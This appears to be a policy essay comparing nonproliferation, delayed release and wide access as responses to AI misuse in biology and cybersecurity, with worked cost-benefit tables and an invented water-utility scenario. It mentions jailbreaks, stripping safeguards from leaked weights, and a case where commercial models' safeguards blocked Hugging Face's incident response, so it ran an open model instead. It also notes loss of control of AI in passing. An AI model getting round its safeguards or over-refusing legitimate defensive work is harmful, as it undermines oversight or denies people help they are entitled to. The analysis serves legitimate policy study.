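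The third lever is safeguards on publicly available models. Besides refusal training and filters, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing starts to involve weapons. They report that some systems with combined safeguards resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. The company could also help a virologist whose identity it had verified while refusing the same request from an anonymous new account. Governments would test the safeguards themselves, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified.

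Hendrycks and his co-authors would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause catastrophic harm. They prefer this to requiring a licence because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to follow it. Liability gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards without an official telling them how. But the incentive weakens for the worst disasters, since no company can pay more in damages than it owns.

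Safeguards can stop many people from misusing a model they access through its developer. That includes most people with little skill, the group that would gain the ability to cause destruction if it became easy. But someone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards.

The plan uses several layers so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Suppose that an identity check, a filter, monitoring and chip controls each stop 90 per cent of would-be attackers. If these barriers fail independently, one attacker in 10,000 gets past all four, which is about the reduction needed in Bostrom's arithmetic. But if somebody publishes the weights, only the chip controls remain, and one attacker in ten gets through. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Their criticism is right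 if weights leak or companies publish them, but the layers do strengthen one another while the weights stay secret.

### When a restriction is worth what it costs

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to decide whether this much control is worthwhile. They divide misuse into three stages: someone acquires the capability, they use it and cause harm, and the authorities and victims respond. With fake pornographic images of real people, for example, a developer can stop its model from producing them, a social network can stop them from spreading, and a court can punish whoever made them.

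Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at the later stages, where measures are less blunt, but they use nuclear weapons to show when earlier intervention is warranted. Nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against, and relying on retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who has them.

To weigh a restriction, they multiply two ratios:

- **Value Ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
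- **Targetedness Ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

The product is the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost, so a restriction pays for itself if the product is above 1. (One sentence of their paper defines the Targetedness Ratio upside down, but in the equation a high value favours the restriction.)

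In an example with invented figures, a biology model provides $1 billion of legitimate value a year. In one case, its expected harm from misuse is $100 million a year, which could mean a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. In the other, it is $10 billion a year, which could mean a one in 1,000 chance of the same catastrophe. Each restriction completely stops whatever it catches.

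| Restriction | Misuse stopped | Legitimate use lost | Product at $100 million | Product at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Accurate filter | 90% | 1% | 9 | 900 |
| Filter that most attackers evade | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 50 |

If the expected harm is $100 million, only the accurate filter is worth having. If it is $10 billion, all three options are. The ban then prevents $10 billion of harm at a cost of $1 billion, a net gain of $9 billion. The accurate filter prevents $9 billion at a cost of $10 million, a net gain of $8.99 billion. The ban is therefore slightly better, and its advantage grows as the expected harm rises. The accurate filter still has by far the best ratio of harm prevented to cost, ninety times the ban's, so choosing by that ratio can be a mistake when the harm is large.

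Someone who favors denying access indefinitely can accept that targeted measures are more efficient and still want a nearly complete ban, because the few attackers who get past a good filter may do more damage than all the legitimate uses are worth. The argument is serious, but it depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure. In the example, changing that probability by a factor of a hundred turns the ban from the worst option into the best.

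Anderljung and Hazell also discuss a real dual-use case. In 2021, two researchers took a model that chemists use to discover drugs and had it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It listed more than 40,000 within hours on a 2015 laptop, and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities appear warranted here because the harm could be severe, attackers could strike in too many places for defenders to cover, and punishment ideally comes before an attack. The restrictions could also be fairly targeted. A company could host the model on its own servers, block results above a certain toxicity, and approve exceptions for scientists who work on countermeasures. It could also keep logs, which might help the police prevent an attack.

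However, the two researchers had built their model with public data and software. Chip controls cannot stop someone using a laptop, the developers had no secrets to protect, and a filter on a hosted model does not affect a chemist who builds their own. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still better if fewer people can do harm. This is true, but on Bostrom's arithmetic a modest reduction does little. Anderljung and Hazell themselves think that measures outside AI probably matter more in this case, such as requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders.

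### Dangers that nobody listed in advance

The filter and the agreement on virologists both target a danger that people have already identified, but the journalist Derek Thompson worries about dangers that no one has identified yet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discusses an earlier essay in which Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI is a "normal" general-purpose technology like electricity or the car. He admires that essay and thinks it fits much of the evidence so far, including American unemployment of under 5 per cent, but he asks what would follow if it were wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." AI that writes its own code, however, might build better AI, which would build better AI again, and might rapidly develop "terrifying capabilities".

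In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his case for government action. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its risks are emergent, meaning that even the developers don't know about them until they appear. He can understand a plan that treats AI as abnormal and has the government write "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan take these views together as implied support for such regulations, and complain that he does not say what the restrictions would be.

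If dangerous capabilities appear without warning, any list of forbidden ones will be out of date, and a government has reason to hold back whole models. This is the best part of Thompson's argument, but because no filter can target an unknown danger, such a restriction has to block a great deal of legitimate use. His argument also supports a temporary hold for testing at least as well as permanent denial, because testing reduces uncertainty about the model.

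In a series of essays that opens with *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat gives a more specific reason to expect new dangers. He argues that human-level assistance from AI could be enough for non-state groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction, especially biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and that systems with superhuman skill in a narrow field could contribute to cheap "superweapons". As in Amodei's account, AI would supply the missing expertise, which would reduce the cost of a biological weapon far more than that of a nuclear bomb.

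In a later essay, Choussat calls the vulnerable world hypothesis likely correct and gives AI nonproliferation as an example of global preventive policing. But he also describes "proliferation by default", in which dangerous AI systems spread because their price falls. Falling prices make restriction both more important and harder to maintain. The superweapons he describes are speculative, so they strengthen the case for restriction only as far as one trusts forecasts about technologies that do not exist.

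### Is there an equivalent of enriched uranium?

Nuclear nonproliferation relies on the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system as in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. The essay concludes that AI has no such input.

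Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates their production and depends on machines from another, ASML in the Netherlands. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce how many a developer needs. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can design them to report their location or lock themselves.

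A deeper flaw in comparing chips to uranium is that a frontier model has to be trained only once. Each bomb consumes its own uranium, so whoever controls the supply limits every further bomb. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but afterwards anyone with a copy of the weights needs only enough computing power to run it. Chips are therefore a much stronger bottleneck for creating a new capability than for using an existing one.

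Model weights are information, not a physical bottleneck. People can copy them without using them up, so in this respect they resemble a weapon's design more than its material. Hendrycks and his co-authors make a similar comparison when they warn that a published "cookbook" for biological weapons would spread irreversibly. Secrecy can protect a design for a long time if few people hold it, but a single leak is enough to end that protection.

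The AI Frontiers essay also points out that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This difference matters for competition between states but less for terrorism, where the nuclear comparison is better than its critics allow. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and that model stays good enough until defences improve.

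Supporters of the analogy can also say that their aim is modest. Some states have nuclear weapons and terrorists apparently do not, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want the same result for AI. Their plan already expects superpowers to have dangerous capabilities, so the common objection that China will catch up with American companies does not refute it unless one of those superpowers lets its companies publish them.

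Anthropic has compared AI to nuclear weapons several times. Thompson asks why, in that case, private companies should build it at all, and anyone who takes the analogy literally has to answer that question. Hendrycks and his co-authors would leave AI development in private hands under tighter security, but governments do not treat nuclear weapons that way.

### Whether restrictions have to keep growing

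Kapoor and Narayanan object that a lasting restriction would have to grow, and they fear it would permanently expand state power over what people may build, publish and study. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and public access to capable models that companies host. It would have to license new releases and perhaps control what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters where they would stop, and whether they would limit the movement of researchers between countries. Because AI keeps changing and other dual-use digital technologies will follow it, governments would have to rebuild the restrictions every few years, which they did not have to do with the nuclear regime.

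Leicht describes how this could happen without anybody intending it. An official first asks whether users could train the safeguards out of an open model. The official then asks whether rivals could copy a hosted model by collecting its answers, whether a paying customer might find a jailbreak, and finally whether a thief could take the weights from a poorly guarded data centre. Each worry is reasonable. Companies can answer only with probabilities, which do not satisfy an intelligence official, so each question leads to another restriction.

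Recent American policy gives this objection some support. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that export controls meant for a narrow set of critical technologies have gradually expanded since 2022 to cover much of the semiconductor and advanced computing industry. Supporters of restriction have also asked for more as models have improved. Amodei now writes that transparency laws and chip controls, which he had long favoured, "are not enough", and cites Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of how powerful AI has become.

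But governments loosen restrictions too. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The conditions include a cap on volume, checks on customers and a 25 per cent fee, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls*. In June 2026 the government banned access to Mythos and blocked the release of a new OpenAI model, then lifted both restrictions by the end of the month, as Lawfare reports. Kapoor and Narayanan's own historical examples include restrictions that were narrowed or dropped. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the final version covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The United States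 also restricted exports of encryption software and later abandoned those controls.

Leicht doubts that AI will follow the example of encryption, because AI relies on large central facilities that a government can control. He thinks a state could even use advanced AI to detect smaller developers catching up. If so, a restriction might last much longer than its critics expect. It would also be much harder to remove, so he wants Congress, civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share the power it creates.

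A defender of indefinite restrictions can answer the objection by fixing the limits in advance. A law could name a few capabilities, such as those of an expert virologist, set a test for each, and exempt models that lack them. It could hold developers liable instead of requiring a licence for each release. If the law were later expanded because someone discovered an equally serious danger, the defender could argue that the expansion was justified.

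Even a fixed rule would apply to more people over time. If only a few companies can build a model above the threshold today but a university department can do it in several years, the same rule will have to cover the department and whoever rents it computing power. Defenders can reply that rules on dangerous pathogens also apply to everyone who handles them, and that most people never notice those rules. For AI, this reply works only if developers can remove the dangerous skills from a model without losing the useful ones, and Leicht thinks advocates of open models should fund research on how to do that. If developers can't separate those skills, a ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would also keep much of the best AI for biology out of general use.

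## The case for delaying release while defenders prepare

Toner argues that restriction should be used only to buy time, because the cost of reaching any fixed capability falls. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best models of the day, which only a few organisations can afford to train. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid. Preventing misuse by terrorists is a target of this second kind. Reaching a fixed level may take a world-class computing cluster at first, but a couple of years later a laptop with a good gaming chip is often enough.

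Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed to build a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already suggested that society would need to use any time gained by controls on computing power to prepare for the wide spread of advanced AI. The biologist Kevin Esvelt made a similar argument about biosecurity in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. He wanted to delay misuse while building systems that could detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections.

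### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time that a delay can provide. The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a dangerous capability, and ends when that capability is widely available. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with this.

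Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is usually a gap to use. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing power for training. The function f improves over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, and this has two effects:

- **Access effect:** the same performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
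- **Performance effect:** the same spending buys better performance each year.

The developers that spend the most tend to reach each new capability first, including the dangerous ones. By the time smaller developers catch up, the leaders usually have better models, which they may be able to use for defence.

But defenders may have no time to prepare before attackers get a dangerous capability. The first model to show one could be small and specialised, and need little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Developers can also miss a capability in testing and discover it only after release. If they have already published the weights, attackers can use the capability as soon as defenders learn about it.

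Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping frontier models private, so that comparable open models appear only months or years later. Researchers can start it earlier by forecasting specific capabilities, for example with trials that measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful task. Forecasting takes nothing away from legitimate users, but defenders who receive a forecast before the model exists cannot yet use that model to build their tools.

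Many of the preparations Toner proposes during the delay do not involve AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, getting new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She describes these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

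She does not claim that the strategy will definitely work. Progress could be so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval and the danger of losing control of AI. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could leave too little time, or require changes that are too hard to make. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and delaying the next model's release would not prevent that. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have shown that such improvements are possible in principle by building software around existing models that let the models complete complex attack sequences they had previously failed.

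### Differential access

Defenders may need access to the restricted model to prepare for its release. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call the solution differential access, which means shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. They introduced the term in a 2025 report on cybersecurity, which describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more capable models.

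| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open models already have | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Attackers benefit too, and nobody has much oversight |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk ones | Vetted users, in tiers | Checks are complex and slow down legitimate users |
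| Deny by default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give a criminal group the abilities of a state | A few defenders under close monitoring | Most defenders go without, and there is less innovation |

To qualify for access to advanced capabilities, an organisation should have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour, and a way to oversee how its staff use the model. Developers would then consider how well the organisation could use the model and how much damage the organisation's failure would do. Makers of operating systems, large cloud companies and major security firms score highly on both. Power and water companies are just as critical but often lack the staff to adopt new tools, so developers would support them or work through their suppliers. Independent security researchers are a lower priority, although they can adopt tools quickly and find flaws that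 affect everyone.

In one example of managed access, the most trusted companies get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to show that a flaw is real, but not to plan a whole attack. Everyone else gets a version that blocks such requests. Under the strictest approach, defenders might never use the model directly, but its operator could simulate an attack on a company's systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos, resembles the 2025 report's scheme for a "rapid response force".

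The main danger of strict denial is what the report calls an offensive overhang, in which most defenders lack the latest capabilities while a few states or companies keep advancing. If one of those states attacks, or someone attacks with a model stolen from a company, defenders face methods they have had no chance to study. The danger grows as the restricted models improve, so a restriction can reduce the number of attackers while making each remaining attack more damaging.

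An article from the policy institute CEPA describes a small case in which safeguards hindered a defender. In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use AI to investigate an attack on its systems. Safeguards on Western commercial models blocked its attempts, so it ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own infrastructure. Prior vetting might have solved the problem, but a company already under attack cannot wait for approval.

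Differential access reduces the overhang but has drawbacks. The chosen defenders become targets for anyone who wants to steal access. Developers need to monitor how people use the model, but a security firm may have good reasons not to show them its clients' data. Early access may also give large companies an advantage over their competitors. Ee and Kraprayoon add that a buffer delays beneficial uses, including potentially lifesaving ones, and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model.

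### A buffer of twelve months and a buffer of four

Suppose early tests suggest a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls water treatment. The buffer is the time from those tests until anyone can download a comparable model. This example and all the durations below are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Months it takes | Complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer confirms what the model can do | 1 | Month 1 |
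| Warning | The developer tells the government and the software makers, and they agree who gets access | 1 | Month 2 |
| Tool-building | The software makers find the flaws, then write and test the fixes | 3 | Month 5 |
| Deployment at large utilities | Utilities with their own security staff install the fixes | 2 | Month 7 |
| Deployment at small utilities | The others install them with outside help | 4 | Month 11 |

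With a twelve-month buffer, every utility is ready with a month to spare. A four-month buffer leaves enough time for detection and warning, but it ends while the software makers are still working on the fixes and before any utility has installed them. Large utilities then remain exposed for up to three months and small ones for up to seven.

If they worked twice as fast, the large utilities would finish in time, after three and a half months, but the small ones would finish after five and a half, which is still too late. Ee and Kraprayoon cite past trends suggesting that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months. At the original pace, only the large utilities would finish within that time.

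The later steps are probably the hardest to speed up. Software makers have to test fixes carefully because a bad one can do serious damage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. Water utilities have to install the fixes without interrupting supply, often on decades-old control systems.

A recent case shows how long deploying fixes can take. A researcher in an OpenAI trusted-access programme found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 69 per cent of websites whose server language is known. PHP's maintainers fixed them, but some systems will stay vulnerable for months or years because their owners lack resources or cannot tolerate downtime, according to *php2shell* by Hacktron, which sells security services. The flaws were among a wave of disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to cyberattacks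 (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

A short delay is sometimes enough. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think defenders might have needed only a few weeks for Mythos, because companies that control important software could use the model to find and fix their own flaws. A short delay is most plausibly enough where the company can also install the fix itself. The hypothetical water utilities have a harder problem because hundreds of separate organisations have to act.

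With only four months, the government would have to choose which utilities to protect first. It could also recommend measures that do not require the new tools, such as asking staff for a second proof of identity when they log in remotely. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote login that lacked this check. Utilities could also practise running their plants by hand and restoring their systems after an attack. These measures could limit the harm until the flaws were fixed.

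The warning may also come late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company might hesitate to tell the government about dangerous biological capabilities in its next model if no rule required disclosure and it feared a ban like the one on Mythos. In the water example, a two-month delay in reporting would leave some small utilities exposed even with a twelve-month buffer.

For biology, a twelve-month buffer may be as inadequate as a four-month one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance all have long lead times. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing, so he thinks even a plan to produce a vaccine in 100 days would be much too slow for a deliberate release. Governments could plausibly put some measures in place within a year, such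 as a rule on screening DNA orders. But they need to start on general defences before anyone knows which pathogen they will face, so it is too late to start the buffer when a finished model is tested.

In the water example, each month added to a four-month buffer removes a month of exposure for the small utilities, up to month eleven. After that, every utility has the fixes, and further delay only keeps the model from people with good uses for it. Supporters of indefinite denial would reply that defences are never this complete. If the fixes stop only some attacks, a longer delay still prevents harm, and the question is again whether it prevents enough to justify keeping the model from those people.

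### Objections to delay

Supporters of indefinite denial can object that a delay without a plan only postpones the attack. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, give the same warning and illustrate it with China's Covid policy. China kept the virus under control for about two years. But its vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA vaccines, and many vulnerable elderly people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

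One response is a plan for American cyber defence modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the government programme that sped up Covid vaccines. Officials would first decide which defenders needed help most urgently. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn frontier models into tools that a hospital or water company could use, and test them on simulated control systems. Finally, engineers would go to the organisations that could not install the tools themselves. One American health agency already has a programme of this kind, with over $40 million to build tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems.

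Public money matters here because security companies have little reason to build products for small, scattered customers with tight budgets.

A harder objection is that some attacks may have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable biological model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. They want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities before they spread, which concedes part of the case for denial. Toner replies that the restriction would fail anyway as the capability became cheaper. These claims could both be true, in which case neither delay nor denial would prevent the attacks for long.

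Supporters of delay also have to say what they would do if defences were not ready in time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model by assessing its risks and demonstrating its safety. This avoids an arbitrary deadline, but if nobody can demonstrate that a model is safe, the delay becomes indefinite. A better test is whether attackers can already download an equally dangerous model. Until they can, waiting still gives defenders time to prepare, but after that, holding back the original mainly hurts defenders.

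The two camps may be closer than they sound. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, which is close to her own view.

People who favour openness object, as CEPA does, that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst disadvantage defenders. Small defenders are most at risk. Hospitals, ports and utilities often spend too little on security, and Ee and Kraprayoon think many have been safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI could end that protection by making attacks cheap, while the best defensive models go to large technology companies.

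Supporters of delay can answer that open release would give a frontier model to a small hospital and its attackers on the same day, but would not give the hospital the staff to use it. The hospital may gain more if its software suppliers get early access and send it fixes. A single security provider can protect hundreds of customers this way.

This answer works less well for independent security researchers, who have the skills to use the model but often no institution to vouch for them. Under managed access, they would probably be among the first to lose dangerous capabilities if a model suddenly improved, even though much of the world's software depends on open-source code they help to check. Developers could vet them individually and give them broader access under monitoring. But there may be tens of thousands of them, and if vetting begins only when a four-month buffer starts, many could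 still be waiting when it ends.

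## The case for wide access and a more resilient society

Anyone can download an openly released model without vetting on the day it appears, including independent researchers, software suppliers, small utilities and attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should mostly accept this and protect what attackers target instead of trying to control the tools. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defended it in their 2026 reply to Thompson, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

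### When a restriction needs special justification

In the reply, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not responsible for the harm. A rule on what AI companies may release burdens the companies and their honest customers as well as the terrorist.
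3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Each feature is a matter of degree, and an intervention that has more of them needs a better justification. Voluntary safety tests before release rank low on this scale. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict sales of sensitive goods. An executive order that made every new model wait for official approval would have all three features. A ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would have only the first two if a legislature openly debated and passed it.

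Drug licensing has the first two features as well. A company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, even if the company has never harmed anyone, and few people find this oppressive. A supporter of restriction can ask governments to treat AI the same way. The best reply is Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in the 2025 essay that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no proper basis. Forecasters have neither a set of similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from, so their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. An AI regulator would therefore be restricting people based on a guess, without the kind of trial results that a drug regulator has.

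Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore not rely on a calculation like Anderljung and Hazell's, in which changing such a guess can turn a total ban from the worst option into the best. They prefer policies that help whether or not the danger proves real, and they hold that a state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But if the pessimists are right, waiting for everyone else to be convinced will also expose people to a danger they did not agree to face.

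### Defences that work against any tool

Kapoor and Narayanan think safeguards inside a model cannot be the main defence. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal finds employees who have posted personal details online, sends each of them a deceptive email to steal their password, and logs in with any passwords that come back. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the plan exists only in the attacker's own software. A safeguard strict enough to block the fraud would therefore also block legitimate marketing emails.

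Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect employees at the point where a malicious message reaches them. They work equally well whether the message came from a person, a company's hosted model, or a stolen copy with its safeguards removed. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan would similarly focus on purchases of materials and equipment.

Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, which could fail if there were a leak or if a discovery made training much cheaper. The damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that many products would come to depend on the same few models and share their flaws. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

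Supporters of wide access draw their main evidence from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have used these tools to great effect because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

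Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a time and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They also accept that AI might upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk. Restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, they grant, and testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think nonproliferation can gain only a few months, so the urgent task is to use them well. This is close to Toner's position.

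Phishing is an easy case in one respect, because each fraudulent email that gets through a filter does limited damage. A filter that stops 99 per cent of them is a success, but stopping 99 per cent of attempts to start a pandemic might not be enough.

People can also support resilience without supporting wide access, since a government can pay for backup generators while a company keeps its best model private. Kapoor and Narayanan sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building up research and official expertise, and preparing directly through measures such as early-warning systems. The fourth group includes open releases and making AI widely available for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend pursuing these policies cautiously because the policies could make a superintelligent AI harder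 to control.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Kapoor and Narayanan's premise that AI resembles past technologies, but accepts that they may be right about policy, because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a systematic way to look for defences. It divides the path from a new capability to its consequences into five stages. Measures at the first two stages change what AI can do or who can get it, while measures at the last three, called adaptation, reduce the harm from a capability that people already have. The table applies this scheme to one of the paper's examples, a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, with a power grid as the target.

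| Stage | What happens | What society can do to prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that could help attack the grid | Leave out the capability, or train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to terrorists | Release it in stages, or only through the company's servers |
| Use | A group uses it to attack the grid | **Avoidance:** detect intruders early, and cooperate with other countries to prosecute them |
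| Initial harm | The power goes off | **Defence:** find and fix flaws with AI, and share information about attacks |
| Impact | People die and businesses lose money | **Remedy:** give hospitals backup power, practise restarting the grid, and compensate victims |

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose that ten groups a year attack a grid, one in five succeeds, and each success costs $1 billion. The expected cost is $2 billion a year. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves their success rate and remedy halves the damage, the cost falls to an eighth, or $250 million. A restriction that kept the model from nine groups in ten would, on its own, reduce the cost to $200 million. Combining the restriction with the other measures would reduce it to $25 million. If the weights then leaked, the cost would rise to $250 million, compared with $2 billion in a society that had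 relied on the restriction alone.

This supports Bernardi and colleagues' recommendation to use adaptation alongside controls on AI, but it also shows the limits of adaptation. If cheap models increased the number of groups from ten to a thousand, the same three measures would still leave an expected cost of $25 billion. Resilience can replace restriction only if defences improve about as fast as the number of capable attackers grows, or if they make most attacks fail no matter how many there are.

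Societies also have to keep adapting as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a threat, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to build protective technologies faster. He calls this programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a protector who takes permanent control. Central authorities also make mistakes that affect everyone, and he cites the years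 the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

Buterin says the most compelling objection came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technology. In response, Buterin accepts two kinds of regulation.

The first is legal liability, mainly for users of AI but also for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophic attack, which would give them a reason to secure it. This might work well for a large cloud company, but a small water utility might not have the money or staff to secure its equipment.

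If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could require new signatures from three international bodies every week and would stop working without them. The signatures would apply to all such chips at once, so no government could easily exempt its own army. His main concern here is superintelligent AI, not terrorism, but like Toner's buffer, the measure is meant to give society time to prepare. He thinks a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

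Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop within about five years. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of decentralised defence, he accepts a drastic temporary restriction, provided it applies to everyone equally.

### The marginal risk of an open model

Opponents of restriction often argue that a model adds little to what attackers can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a test. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of misuse that an open model creates, compared with existing technology or with closed models. Their test has six steps:

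1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six, on its own, showed an increase in risk, but they did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

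They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders had used similar tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people with little skill could make them with open models adapted to a particular victim, and good defences seemed hard to find. But they thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, since many ran on an ordinary phone or laptop. They recommended acting against the adapted models and the images themselves.

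The result for finding software flaws dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at this task. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about an open model as capable as Mythos, although anyone can run the test again.

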